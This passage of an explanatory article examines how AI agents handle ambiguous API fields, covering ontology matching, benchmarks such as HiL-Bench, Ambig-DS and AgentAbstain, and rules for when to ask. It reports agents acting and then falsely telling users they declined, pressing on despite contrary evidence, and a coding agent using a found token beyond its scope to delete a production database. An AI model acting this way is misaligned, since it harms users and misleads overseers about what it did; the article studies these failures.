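|---|---|---|
| No expert | 0.880 | 0.913 |
| 0% | 0.912 | 0.932 |
| 10% | 0.893 | 0.909 |
| 20% | 0.881 | 0.887 |
| 30% | 0.873 | 0.865 |

LogMap does no better with an expert who is wrong 20% of the time than it does alone, and it does worse when the expert is wrong 30% of the time. ALIN already loses accuracy at a 10% error rate.

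In Lushnei and colleagues' tests, by contrast, LogMap generally still benefited from a 30% expert. One likely reason is that the expert had fewer questions to answer. On the anatomy task, the expert was consulted about 259 candidates with their version of LogMap and 1,164 with the OAEI version. Many of the extra questions probably concerned matches that LogMap would have got right by itself, so a wrong answer could only make the result worse. An agent that asks people about field meanings faces the same risk if it lets a hurried answer override good evidence.

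### Treating related things as the same

The correspondences so far link concepts. To link individual things, OWL has `owl:sameAs`, which means that two names refer to the same thing, so everything true of one is true of the other. People who use it to connect two records that belong together may intend a much weaker claim.

Suppose someone at the bank uses `owl:sameAs` to link the sales record for a company, Berg Ltd, to Berg's current account, because both records concern the same customer. Someone else links the sales record to Berg's savings account in the same way. Together, the links imply that the two accounts are the same account. An agent that asks for the current account's balance then gets two figures, and if it closes the current account, it may close the savings account too.

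If the bank has declared that nothing can be both a customer and a product, a reasoner will reject the first link. If it has declared only that each account has exactly one balance, the reasoner will find a contradiction when the two balances differ. Without either statement, the reasoner will accept both links. The bank should have used a relation such as "holds account", which would connect the records without merging them.

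Rovai's study shows that the same confusion can cause many errors when it occurs between concepts. An expert had recorded 13 correspondences between IES and HQDM as "close matches", a label with no strict logical meaning. When Rovai treated them as exact equivalences, 100 more concepts became unsatisfiable, including "Witness" and "Customer". The merged ontology also implied 218 new relations between concepts from the same source ontology, for example that every investigation is a state.

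The merged ontology still passed a consistency check, which Rovai says is the check most systems run. Consistency requires only that all the statements can be true together, and they can if there are no witnesses. The contradiction would appear when someone loaded the first witness record.

A single match caused all 100 failures. It linked an IES concept to an HQDM concept that was already unsatisfiable because of an error in HQDM. A failed check therefore doesn't always mean the match is wrong.

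To fix this, Rovai tested each direction of a match separately. "Every IES Entity is an HQDM individual" caused no problems, but the reverse would have made every arrest an Entity. The resulting alignment has 21 one-way statements and passes both the coherence and conservativity checks. It shows that a reasoner can determine the strength of a match, but the method didn't test whether a reasoner can find one, because it started from the expert's pairs, including the correct counterpart for "Event".

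Language models may need help with this choice. *LLM Driven Justified Ontology Alignment* (2026) found that the models proposed good candidates when names were similar but were weaker at distinguishing meanings and choosing the right relation.

### What an API would have to declare

An ordinary OpenAPI document describes the form of the data, which gives a reasoner almost nothing to work with. To make these checks possible, a provider would have to add:

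- the concept that each field, code or identifier refers to, for example that `account_id` identifies a customer;
- how the concepts relate, for example that every account is a customer;
- which concepts never overlap;
- how many values a thing can have, such as one balance per account;
- whether a link to another system's concept means "the same", "a kind of" or only "related to".

The agent would also have to write down its reading as a correspondence, because a reasoner can't check an unstated assumption.

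This approach would suit payment status codes. A bank could declare that ACSC reports an entry on the payer's account, that ACCC reports one on the payee's, and that no entry is on both. The bicycle shop could declare that "payment received" means an entry on the payee's account. If the agent then equated ACSC with "payment received", the concept would become unsatisfiable, meaning that no entry could fit it, and the agent would detect the wrong match before the warehouse shipped anything.

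The refund field is harder because an amount can be both gross and net, as on an untaxed sale. If a provider declared that no amount is both, the statement would be false and a reasoner could reject correct matches. A sentence in the description of `amount` would be simpler and safer. Similarly, a company's declaration that customers and suppliers are disjoint becomes false when a supplier buys something.

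Providers could start with a few disjointness statements between broad concepts, because narrower concepts inherit them. For example, stating that no customer is a product implies that no corporate client is a savings account.

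## Benchmarks that test whether agents ask

Without declarations that a reasoner can check, an agent has to notice for itself that a field is unclear and ask someone what it means. Most benchmarks don't test whether it will, because they give complete instructions and score only the result. An agent that guesses correctly scores the same as one that asked.

In April 2026, researchers at Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations for AI models, released a benchmark of asking called HiL-Bench, for "human in the loop". Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, describe how annotators took 150 coding tasks and 150 database tasks from existing benchmarks and removed or obscured information that an agent needs. The 300 tasks have 1,131 gaps, three to five in each:

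| Kind of gap | Share | Example from a database task |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | 42% | Count the "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick" |
| Ambiguous | 36% | Include countries "in the Middle East", which people list differently |
| Contradictory | 22% | Report on northern California schools, but the schools listed are in the south |

The agent can call a tool named `ask_human`, which uses a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, instead of a person. The model compares each question with the task's list of gaps. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the exact answer, such as how many seconds a "quick" pit stop may take. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question".

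The annotators could use a gap only if it prevented a correct solution and an experienced developer couldn't guess the answer. That ruled out conventional values such as three retries. The researchers also required that reference models pass each task no more than 5% of the time without the tool, and that at least one model pass it about 90% of the time with all the answers supplied. So if a model does well with the answers but badly with the tool, the main reason is that it didn't ask.

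### Gaps that surface during the work

An agent asked to count quick pit stops may reasonably expect the database or the company's notes to define "quick". It has to check both and find no definition before it learns that it needs to ask. Elfeki and colleagues call this progressive discovery.

Claude Opus 4.6 found 63% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the schema, the data and the business notes. It found 11% when it had the tasks and the `ask_human` tool but no access to those sources. Its detection of contradictions fell the least, because the conflicting statements often both appear in the request.

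An agent that asks all its questions before it starts would therefore miss most of these gaps. This matters for products that encourage questions during planning and discourage them afterwards.

### Scoring questions with Ask-F1

An agent could find more gaps by asking about everything, so the benchmark also counts wasted questions. Its main measure, Ask-F1, has the same form as the F1 score in schema matching:

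- Precision = relevant questions / all questions
- Recall = gaps resolved / all gaps
- Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different gap. Its precision is 4/50, or 8%, and its recall is 4/5, or 80%:

Ask-F1 = 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / (0.08 + 0.80) ≈ 14.5%

A simple average of precision and recall would give 44%, which is far too high for an agent that wasted 46 questions. If the agent had found the same four gaps with five questions, its Ask-F1 would be 80%.

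The score depends on which questions Llama accepts as relevant. It rejects very broad questions, and a question that covers two gaps gets credit for only one. It recognised 91% of the questions that humans had labelled valid. At that rate, an agent that asks four good questions has about a 69% chance (0.91^4) of getting all four answers at the first attempt. The agent can rephrase a rejected question, but the rejection still lowers its precision.

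### With all the information, and with the option to ask

A model passes a task if at least one of three attempts is correct. The original results were:

| Tasks | Model | Passed with all information | Passed with the option to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62% | 62% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60% | 47% |
| Database | GPT-5.4 Pro | 86% | 17% | 23% | 38% |
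| Database | GPT-5.3 Codex | 87% | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 12% | 36% | 28% |
| Coding | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 7% | 38% | 57% |
| Coding | GPT-5.4 Pro | 64% | 2% | 31% | 61% |
| Coding | GPT-5.3 Codex | 72% | 3% | 26% | 69% |

A longer table in the same paper gives slightly different figures for some models, including 39% and 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 when it had the option to ask.

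The drops are so large partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass, and the database tasks have four on average. If an agent finds each gap with a probability of 62%, independently of the others, it has about a 15% chance of finding all four in one attempt and about a 38% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. Claude's actual score was 38%. The same calculation gives 34% for Gemini, which also matches its score. The exact agreement is partly luck, since repeated attempts by one model aren't independent. But the calculation shows that a model can ask about most of the gaps and still fail most of the tasks.

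The calculation predicts that GPT-5.4 Pro would pass less than 1% of the database tasks. It passed 17%, probably because it resolved every gap in some tasks and few or none in the rest.

Elfeki and colleagues suggest that models find fewer gaps in coding tasks than in database questions because they have learned so much general engineering practice that they fill gaps with familiar patterns. Database questions are more likely to depend on something specific to one company, which makes a missing definition easier to notice. By that reasoning, a refund field called `amount` may be more like a coding task, because models have been trained on many such fields and can supply a familiar meaning.

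### How the model families fail

The GPT models asked between 1.0 and 1.8 questions per task, although the average task had almost four gaps. They usually formed a wrong belief early and acted on it. In one task, according to the business notes, a column called `economic_resilience` did not exist in the production database. GPT-5.4 still used it to measure "stable economic conditions". In another task, it had to find mentorship badges but dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge.

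Claude Opus 4.6 explored much more than other models, using up to five times as many tokens, and was more likely to notice that something was wrong. But it often submitted an answer anyway. In one category of database failures, where an agent pursues the wrong goal or invents information, Claude had clear evidence that its answer was wrong in 45% of cases. That figure covers only 20 runs, all without a tool for asking questions. When Claude had the tool, the share was still 40%.

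Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the most questions on database tasks, 6.6 on average, and more than half were irrelevant. On coding tasks it asked only 2.7. Without the tool for asking questions, it often explored a database and never ran the decisive query. With the tool, it was more likely to act but often ran the wrong query.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, sorted the failures into categories, and the researchers checked samples by hand, so each category's share is approximate. The differences in how many questions each model asked don't depend on that sorting.

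### Training a model to ask

Elfeki and colleagues also tested whether training can improve asking. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a numerical reward, on Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. The reward had three parts:

- +0.3 for each question that targets one of the task's gaps
- −0.1 for each question that is irrelevant or repeats one the tool has already answered
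- at the end, the share of the task's gaps that the model asked about

Ask-F1 was not used directly as a reward because it gives one number at the end of a task, and the model can learn little from it about any single question.

If a task has four gaps and the model finds three of them with five questions, it earns 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 3/4 = 1.45. If it asks nothing, it earns 0. The agent that asked 50 questions in the earlier example would earn 4 × 0.3 − 46 × 0.1 + 4/5 = −2.6.

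These amounts still encourage the model to ask when a question has only a small chance of finding a gap. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 and a wasted question subtracts 0.1. A question therefore raises the total on average if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new gap.

The researchers trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 coding tasks, then tested them on 30 other tasks of each kind. Precision, recall and the pass rate all rose in both domains, although the reward did not depend on completing the task. Each version also improved on the kind of task it wasn't trained on, but by less.

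Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve, rather than rules for one kind of work. The transfer supports this, and the rise in precision means the model didn't just ask more questions. But every task in training and testing had at least three gaps. The model may partly have learned that HiL-Bench tasks always have something missing, and how to phrase a question so that Llama accepts it. Testing it on complete tasks, where it shouldn't need to ask anything, would help separate these explanations.

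### Scores on current models

Newer models do much better. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the public results page, listed these scores in early December 2026:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.7 |

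The column has no label, but it probably shows the combined pass rate, because the scores for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex match those in the paper. Claude Opus 4.6 has risen from 24% in the paper to 38.3, which suggests that the test conditions have changed and account for part of the apparent progress. Developers may also have trained on the 200 public tasks. Even so, a rise to almost 80% in eight months is too large to dismiss.

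If these are pass rates, they also don't penalize agents for asking irrelevant questions. Muse Wonder may have asked four questions per task or forty to reach 79.7.

Agents' ability to ask still seems to lag behind their coding ability. Scale Labs reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 57.0 on HiL-Bench and 99.4 on SWE-Bench Pro V2. SWE-Bench Pro V2 is a newer version of the benchmark that supplied HiL-Bench's coding tasks, but Opus 5 ran in different software there, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

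All the HiL-Bench scores come from a research harness called SWE-agent. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026) tried the tasks in commercial coding products, most of which have their own tools for asking the user a question. The agents rarely used these tools with default settings. In some products, the built-in instructions strongly discouraged questions once the agent had started writing code.

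The researchers then added a custom question tool and detailed instructions on when and how to ask. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, went from passing 7% of tasks to 53%. Its biggest gain came from combining warnings such as "you will fail this task if you do not ask" with a ban on inferring answers from existing code. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, rose only from 3% to 15% with the best instructions. It responded more to the ban on inference than to the threat of failure.

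A company can't assume that instructions that work for one agent will work for another. The wording that helped Codex raised its average from 0.5 questions per run to 4.7. That is about right when every task has three to five gaps, but with the same wording Codex might well ask pointless questions about a task that has none.

### Predicting the wrong column

*Ambig-DS*, by Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues at the drug company Novo Nordisk (2026), tests agents that build statistical models from a table of data. It includes complete tasks as well as ambiguous ones, so the researchers could measure unnecessary questions.

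In one task, the agent has to predict how many bicycles people will hire. The original instructions name the column to predict, `count`. The ambiguous version renames that column `val_1`, adds a decoy column called `val_2`, and gives only the instruction to "predict value". The decoy has the same spread of values and is usually about as predictable as the real column, so the agent can't identify the right one by exploring the data.

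Across 51 such tasks, when the agents were not offered help, GPT-5.4 predicted the wrong column in 63% of runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 59%, GPT-5.4 Nano in 47%, Gemini 3 Flash in 43% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 39%. These error rates alone aren't surprising, because an agent guessing between two columns will be wrong about half the time. But at most 4% of any model's final answers flagged the ambiguity in a way the user could act on.

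When the agents could ask one question before starting, the share of wrong columns fell to 4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 24% for GPT-5.4.

Another 61 tasks left out the metric, the rule for scoring the predictions. For instance, an agent had to find cacti in aerial photographs without knowing whether to submit probabilities or yes-or-no labels. The researchers tested two prompts, one that encouraged questions and one that discouraged them. With the discouraging prompt, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Nano silently chose a default in 100% of runs with a missing metric, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 97%.

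The 100% figure overstates the problem. In separate runs where GPT-5.4 could not ask, 72% of its submissions still suited the intended metric, and its average score fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Many metrics have a customary choice that is often right. GPT-5.4 Nano did worse, mainly because it made no real attempt at the task in about half of its submissions.

The same discouraging prompt worked well for Gemini 3.1 Pro when the ambiguity was about which column to predict, with the model asking in 94% of the ambiguous tasks and in none of the complete ones. An agent can see that either of two similar columns could be the target, but it can fill in the usual metric without noticing that it has made a choice.

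With the encouraging prompt, agents asked about more of the ambiguous tasks but also about complete ones. In the column tasks, 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's unnecessary questions were about style. In the metric tasks, 85% of Gemini 3 Flash's unnecessary questions were ones the answerer would not handle, such as requests for advice on how to build the model. None of the five models asked at the right times in both sets of tasks under either prompt.

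### Recognising ambiguity without raising it

An agent that doesn't ask a clarifying question may have missed the ambiguity, or may have noticed it and carried on. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tried to distinguish these cases by giving ten models 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has a different answer for each film version.

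Most models correctly identified 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether each question was ambiguous. When they had to answer the same questions, they almost always did so without asking for clarification. The two Claude 3.5 models asked most often, in up to about 5% of ambiguous cases.

The gap is probably smaller than these numbers suggest. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent recognition was only a tendency to say "ambiguous". A developer who has the agent judge in a separate step whether a field is ambiguous can expect false alarms. In the other condition, the prompt told the models to answer, so they had a reason not to ask. The models, which included Claude 3.5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, were also old by 2026, and none of them was acting as an agent.

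When Su and Cardie added relevant Wikipedia passages, the models answered more accurately but asked for clarification even less often, whether or not the question was ambiguous. The passages seem to have made the questions look answerable. A long tool description could have the same effect on an agent, even if the description never mentions tax.

### Pairs of tasks: act on one, hold back on the other

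*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. In one task the agent has everything it needs and should act, while in the other it should refuse or ask, for example because a file's metadata gives its version as 2024 but the official registry gives 2025. A model gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or never acts scores 0%, and one that decides at random can expect at most 25%.

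Of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest with 59.5%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4%, but the two had a different mix of errors. Gemini acted correctly in 90.5% of the tasks where it should act and held back in 65.4% of those where it shouldn't. Opus 4.7 acted correctly in 76.5% and held back in 79.0%. On average, the 17 models acted correctly in 80.6% and held back in 59.1%.

The models were best at noticing that they lacked a necessary tool, getting an average of 67% of pairs correct. They did worst when evidence conflicted, as with the two version dates, averaging 28%. So a visible conflict doesn't guarantee that an agent will stop, although Gemini 3.1 Pro did notice the competing columns in Ambig-DS. Among the tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, in 74% of the failures a tool had already returned the evidence and the agent went ahead anyway.

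They were also no more careful when a mistake would change something. They held back correctly in 58.5% of tasks that involved actions such as sending an e-mail or deleting a file, compared with 61.8% of tasks that asked only for information.

Seven models left a traveller without a seat by cancelling a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it acted and then told the user that it had declined. An overseer who read only the final message would think that nothing had happened. GPT-5.1 made this false claim in about 10% of the runs that involved real changes, and GPT-5.2 in about 9%.

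AgentAbstain counts both asking a question and refusing as successes. Counting a refusal as a success makes sense for dangerous requests. But if the billing team could explain `amount` in ten seconds, an agent that refuses to issue the refund avoids an error without doing the job. HiL-Bench is stricter on this point, because an agent succeeds only if it gets the answer and uses it.

### Perfect answerers and planted gaps

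In HiL-Bench, someone always answers the agent's questions immediately and correctly. A real colleague may be on holiday or may share the agent's misreading, just as Citibank's reviewers shared the same misreading. If a person answers each question correctly 90% of the time, all four answers in a database task will be right only 66% of the time. Similarly, some matchers in the ontology tests did worse after consulting an unreliable expert.

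The simulated answerer is also less helpful than a colleague in some ways. It calls vague questions irrelevant, while most people would ask what the agent meant. Stoisser and colleagues similarly note that their own test understates what a conversation could achieve by allowing only one question, but overstates it by guaranteeing a truthful answer.

A correct answer may also come too late for an agent to recover fully. In another set of tests, Scale Labs removed information from long workflows and let Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 ask about it. Asking recovered a significant part of the lost performance, but not all.

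Annotators planted the gaps in HiL-Bench and excluded any that an agent could fill by guessing. The benchmark therefore shows what happens when guessing fails, but not how often it fails in practice.

Planted gaps may also be easier to notice than natural ones. An agent has some reason to wonder what an undefined "quick" or a column called `val_1` means. Citibank's staff had no such reason to question Flexcube's PRINCIPAL field, because its name seemed to explain it. The annotators needed a definite answer for every gap, so the benchmark leaves out questions that nobody in the company has settled.

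The opposite worry is that training agents to ask will make them tiresome. Ask-F1 discourages needless questions, but it penalizes them all equally, whether they take five seconds to dismiss or send a colleague searching through old contracts. People who receive too many needless questions may also start to answer carelessly, which no simulated answerer does.

### How often deployed agents stop to ask

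Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses about 500,000 sessions of ordinary Claude Code use from late 2025 and early 2026, without separating them by Claude model. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Cosmic, a software company, reads Anthropic's chart as showing that, on the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked a question in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%. A turn ends when Claude finishes, asks something or is stopped by the user.

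Most of the stops had little to do with ambiguity. When Claude Code paused on its own, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and only 13% of the pauses were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In some of those cases, Claude probably should have asked first.

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Claude also did the classifying, and nearly all the work was software engineering. The data also can't reveal misreadings that went unnoticed, which is harder to fix. If Claude chose the wrong reading of a field without asking and the user didn't catch it, the session would contain no question or interruption and would look the same as one where nothing was ambiguous.

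## A procedure for detecting an ambiguous field and deciding whether to ask

An agent that sees only one reading of a field has nothing to ask about. It needs a routine that makes it look for a second reading before it acts. One such routine has six steps, shown here for the refund field `amount`:

| Step | In the refund example | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the plausible readings | The amount includes tax, or the server adds it | Tested, but mostly on unclear requests, not unclear fields |
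| 2. Find where they lead to different actions | On any taxed invoice | Tested on database queries |
| 3. Run a read-only test that separates them | Compare an old refund with what the customer received | Tested on search APIs and databases |
| 4. Estimate the loss if the chosen reading is wrong | €22.61 too much on this invoice | A proposal, since researchers have set the losses in their tests themselves |
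| 5. Act, ask or stop | Ask the billing team | Tested with simulated users |
| 6. Record the answer where the next agent will read it | Add a sentence to the tool description | Partly tested, by adding accepted values to a schema |

The sequence as a whole is a proposal, and nobody appears to have tested it from start to finish.

### Looking for a case where the readings differ

For the first step, a fixed list of things to check is probably safer than asking the agent whether a field is clear, because a familiar name can make an ambiguous field look clear. For a number, the list might include the unit, currency, tax treatment and period. For an action, it might include what else the action affects and whether anyone can undo it.

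The agent can then drop any reading that would not change what it does. If two readings remain, it should look for existing data that fits only one of them, such as an old refund on a taxed invoice. If someone sent 119 and the customer received €119.00, the amount includes tax. A refund on an untaxed sale would not help, because its net and gross amounts are equal.

This test only reads records. A small trial refund would also show which reading is correct, but it moves money, so the agent needs permission or a test account. For search filters, SilentProbe's comparison of three calls can distinguish the readings without changing any data.

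### When a question is worth its cost

If no safe test settles the matter, the agent has to decide whether to interrupt someone. Decision theorists worked out in the 1960s how to value information before acquiring it. Its value is the expected improvement in the result from being able to choose with the information instead of without it. In the simplest case, where the answer is always right and a correct reading causes no loss, the agent should ask when

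p × L > c

Here p is the probability that the agent's reading is wrong, L is the loss if it is wrong, and c is the loss from asking.

Suppose an agent is entering a purchase order, and there is a 3% chance that it has misread a field in a way that would waste the order's whole value. Asking takes 15 minutes of a colleague's time, which costs €15.

| Order | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|
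| €40,000 | 3% × €40,000 = €1,200 | Ask |
| €200 | 3% × €200 = €6 | Act |

The two costs are equal for an order of €500.

Real colleagues are sometimes wrong, and sometimes the best choice is to do nothing. If e is the probability that the answer is wrong and the agent simply follows it, the three options compare like this:

| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Act on the likeliest reading | p × L |
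| Ask and follow the answer | c + e × L |
| Stop and report the problem | The cost of leaving the task undone |

For the €40,000 order, asking a colleague who is wrong 2% of the time lowers the expected cost from €1,200 to €815. If the colleague is wrong 5% of the time, asking raises it to €2,015, so the agent should find someone who knows the field better.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of this rule. Its system, REVOIR, keeps several guesses about what the user wants, each weighted by how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR simulates the user's answer to each question it might ask and estimates how much better its next action would be with that answer. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

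On ambiguous general-knowledge questions with GPT-5.4 mini, two methods that only try to reduce uncertainty came close to REVOIR's accuracy but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions. This makes sense because a question can remove a lot of uncertainty about something that doesn't affect the result.

In a second test, an agent had to cook meals for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied about half of the preferences, roughly as many as an agent that always asked, but it asked one-eleventh as many questions. When it also had examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56–59%.

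REVOIR asked less often when the simulated user could correct a wrong answer afterwards. That makes sense in a conversation, where the user sees the answer. An agent that issues refunds shouldn't count on corrections, because the mistake may go unnoticed.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that ordinary agents asked very few questions when the researchers set the models' reasoning effort above "low". The models seem to use the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to consider whether to ask. Telling an agent to think harder therefore probably won't replace explicitly comparing the downsides of asking and not asking. However, both tests used simulated users, and the uncertainty was about what the user wanted. Neither involved a field whose meaning only a billing team knew.

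### One misreading across 5,000 orders

The rule gives the wrong result for small orders if the agent applies it to each one separately. Suppose the company places 5,000 orders of €200 that all use the same field. The expected loss per order is €6, less than the €15 cost of asking, so the agent never asks. Over all the orders, the expected loss is €30,000, which one question could have prevented.

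The agent interprets the field the same way for every order, so the orders are either all correct or all wrong. There is a 97% chance that the company loses nothing and a 3% chance that it loses €1 million. Typing errors at the same rate would also cost €30,000 on average, but they would spoil about 150 orders every time, and someone would probably notice the pattern. A small company might survive losing €30,000 but not €1 million.

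Asking about all 5,000 orders would also be too expensive, at €75,000. The company should calculate the cost of asking per field, because one answer applies to every later order. On these figures, asking pays for itself by the third order.

Someone would probably notice a misreading before the last order. If they noticed it after 100 orders, the expected loss would be €600, still 40 times the cost of asking.

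An agent that handles one order and then starts afresh can't see this total. The company could tell it how many transactions use each field, or settle what the important fields mean before the agent starts work. If the company uses a field 5,000 times, a 15-minute question about it takes little time per use, so it isn't needless even if the agent usually turns out to be right.

### Estimating the chance of a misreading

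The 3% in these examples is an assumption. The simplest way to estimate the real figure is to run the model several times and see whether it chooses different readings. *Towards Agents That Know When They Don't Know* describes an agent for biomedical databases that does this when it selects tables, and measures the disagreement as entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of runs that chose option i. Entropy is 0 if all the runs agree and 1 if they split evenly between two options. If seven of ten runs send 119 and three send 100, the entropy is 0.88.

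Disagreement between runs is a good reason to ask, but agreement is only weak evidence that the agent doesn't need to. If ten runs all send 119, the model might still choose something else up to 26% of the time, at the 95% confidence level. About 100 identical answers would lower that limit to 3%, but the model could still be consistently wrong. Every SilentProbe attempt to find certified cars, for example, asked for `used` ones.

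Repeated runs also take time, and Matsnev (2026) argues in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* that response-time limits rule them out for many deployed agents. Matsnev instead proposes prompting the model for two separate judgements: how confident it is in the action and how uncertain it is about the request.

Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, take the estimate from the tool's schema instead. They argue that the spread of a model's answers mixes up the model's own limitations with what the request leaves open. Their system, SAGE-Agent, assigns each parameter a certainty:

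- 1 if the request specifies the value
- 1/k if the value is missing and the schema permits k values
- a tiny number if the value is missing and could be anything

It multiplies these to get the certainty of a complete call. One example in the paper is a user who writes "cancel my subscription". If the user has three subscriptions and can either pause or permanently cancel each one, there are six possible calls, each with a certainty of 1/6. Asking which subscription the user means would raise the certainty of the best call to 1/2, a gain of 1/3. Asking whether to pause or cancel would raise it to 1/3, a gain of 1/6. Of the two, SAGE-Agent would ask about the subscription first. It subtracts a penalty for asking about the same parameter again, and stops asking when the remaining gain is too small.

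On ambiguous requests with GPT-4o, SAGE-Agent got 59.7% of the tool calls right and asked an average of 1.39 questions. The best alternative got 55.7% right and asked nearly twice as many questions, 2.56 on average. SAGE-Agent still asked 1.08 questions per task when the request was already complete.

SAGE-Agent detects missing values, so it misses the ambiguity in fields like `amount`. The user asked for a refund of €119, so the value is specified and its certainty is 1, even though it is unclear whether the amount includes tax. If the provider added a parameter called `tax_basis` with the values `gross` and `net`, the certainty would fall to 1/2 and the agent would have a reason to ask. The method also treats all wrong calls as equally bad, so a company would have to add the losses from different errors itself.

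Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can put a limit on how often an agent errs. In 2023, robotics researchers used it to decide when a robot controlled by a language model should ask for help, for instance when someone mentions "the bowl" and there are two bowls on the table. For business fields, it could work like this:

1. Collect past cases in which someone has confirmed the right reading.
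2. Record the probability that the model gave to the right reading in each case.
3. Set a cutoff low enough that few right readings fall below it. With 99 cases and a tolerated error of 3%, the cutoff is the third-lowest of the recorded probabilities.
4. For a new field, keep every reading at or above the cutoff. Act if exactly one remains, and otherwise ask.

If the cutoff is 0.15 and the model gives "includes tax" 0.80 and "excludes tax" 0.20, the agent keeps both readings and asks. The readings it keeps will include the right one at least 97% of the time on average, if the new field resembles the old ones. This condition is hard to meet when the company connects to a new vendor. The method also fails if the right reading was never on the list.

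It also needs a lot of data to protect large transactions. For a €40,000 order, the error rate would have to be 0.0375% to bring the expected loss down to €15, and the company would need at least 2,666 confirmed cases to show that. Few companies could collect that many, because a thousand refunds through one field share one reading and count as a single case.

When the agent has no good estimate of the chance of a misreading, it can instead calculate how low that chance must be to justify acting without asking. For the €40,000 order, it must be below 1 in 2,667. An agent can't justify that much confidence when the field's entire description is "The amount to refund."

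### Why agreement between models can mislead

A company might try to reduce the probability of misreading a field by asking several models what it means. Their agreement is weaker evidence the more often they would agree on a wrong reading.

Suppose there is initially a 10% chance that `amount` excludes tax, and three models all read it as including tax. If each model is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong falls to about 0.015%. The expected loss on a €40,000 order is about €6, so the agent should act without asking.

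But if the field's name suggests the same reading to all of them, as PRINCIPAL did to Citibank's reviewers, they might agree on "includes tax" 95% of the time when it is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong. Their agreement only lowers the chance of an error from 10% to 9.5%. The expected loss is about €3,800, so the agent should ask. The three answers are identical in both cases, so the company can't tell from them which calculation applies.

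### The deletion of PocketOS's database

On April 24, 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was working in staging, the company's test environment, when a credential didn't work. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent one request, `volumeDelete`, with the volume's identifier. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete data. The request was valid, and Railway deleted the volume, which held production data.

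When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only". It said it had not checked whether other environments shared the volume and had not read Railway's documentation on the subject.

A model's later explanation of its own behaviour isn't a reliable record of what caused it. Futurism makes a similar point about Crane's account, which relies heavily on the agent's explanation. Crane's post doesn't include a session log confirming what the agent read. Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the request and the token but can't establish what the agent assumed.

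The documentation would have answered at least two of the questions that the agent should have raised:

| Question | Natural assumption | What the documentation contained |
|---|---|---|
| Does the deletion affect only staging? | Yes, because the task is in staging | A separate query for a "volume in a specific environment", but no direct answer |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, for 48 hours, as in Railway's dashboard | The call will "permanently delete the volume and all its data" |
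| Do the backups survive? | Yes, since that is what backups are for | "Wiping a volume deletes all backups" |

The first two entries in the last column come from Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* and the third from Railway's *Backups*. The query for a volume in a specific environment only reads data, so the agent could have used it to investigate before deleting anything.

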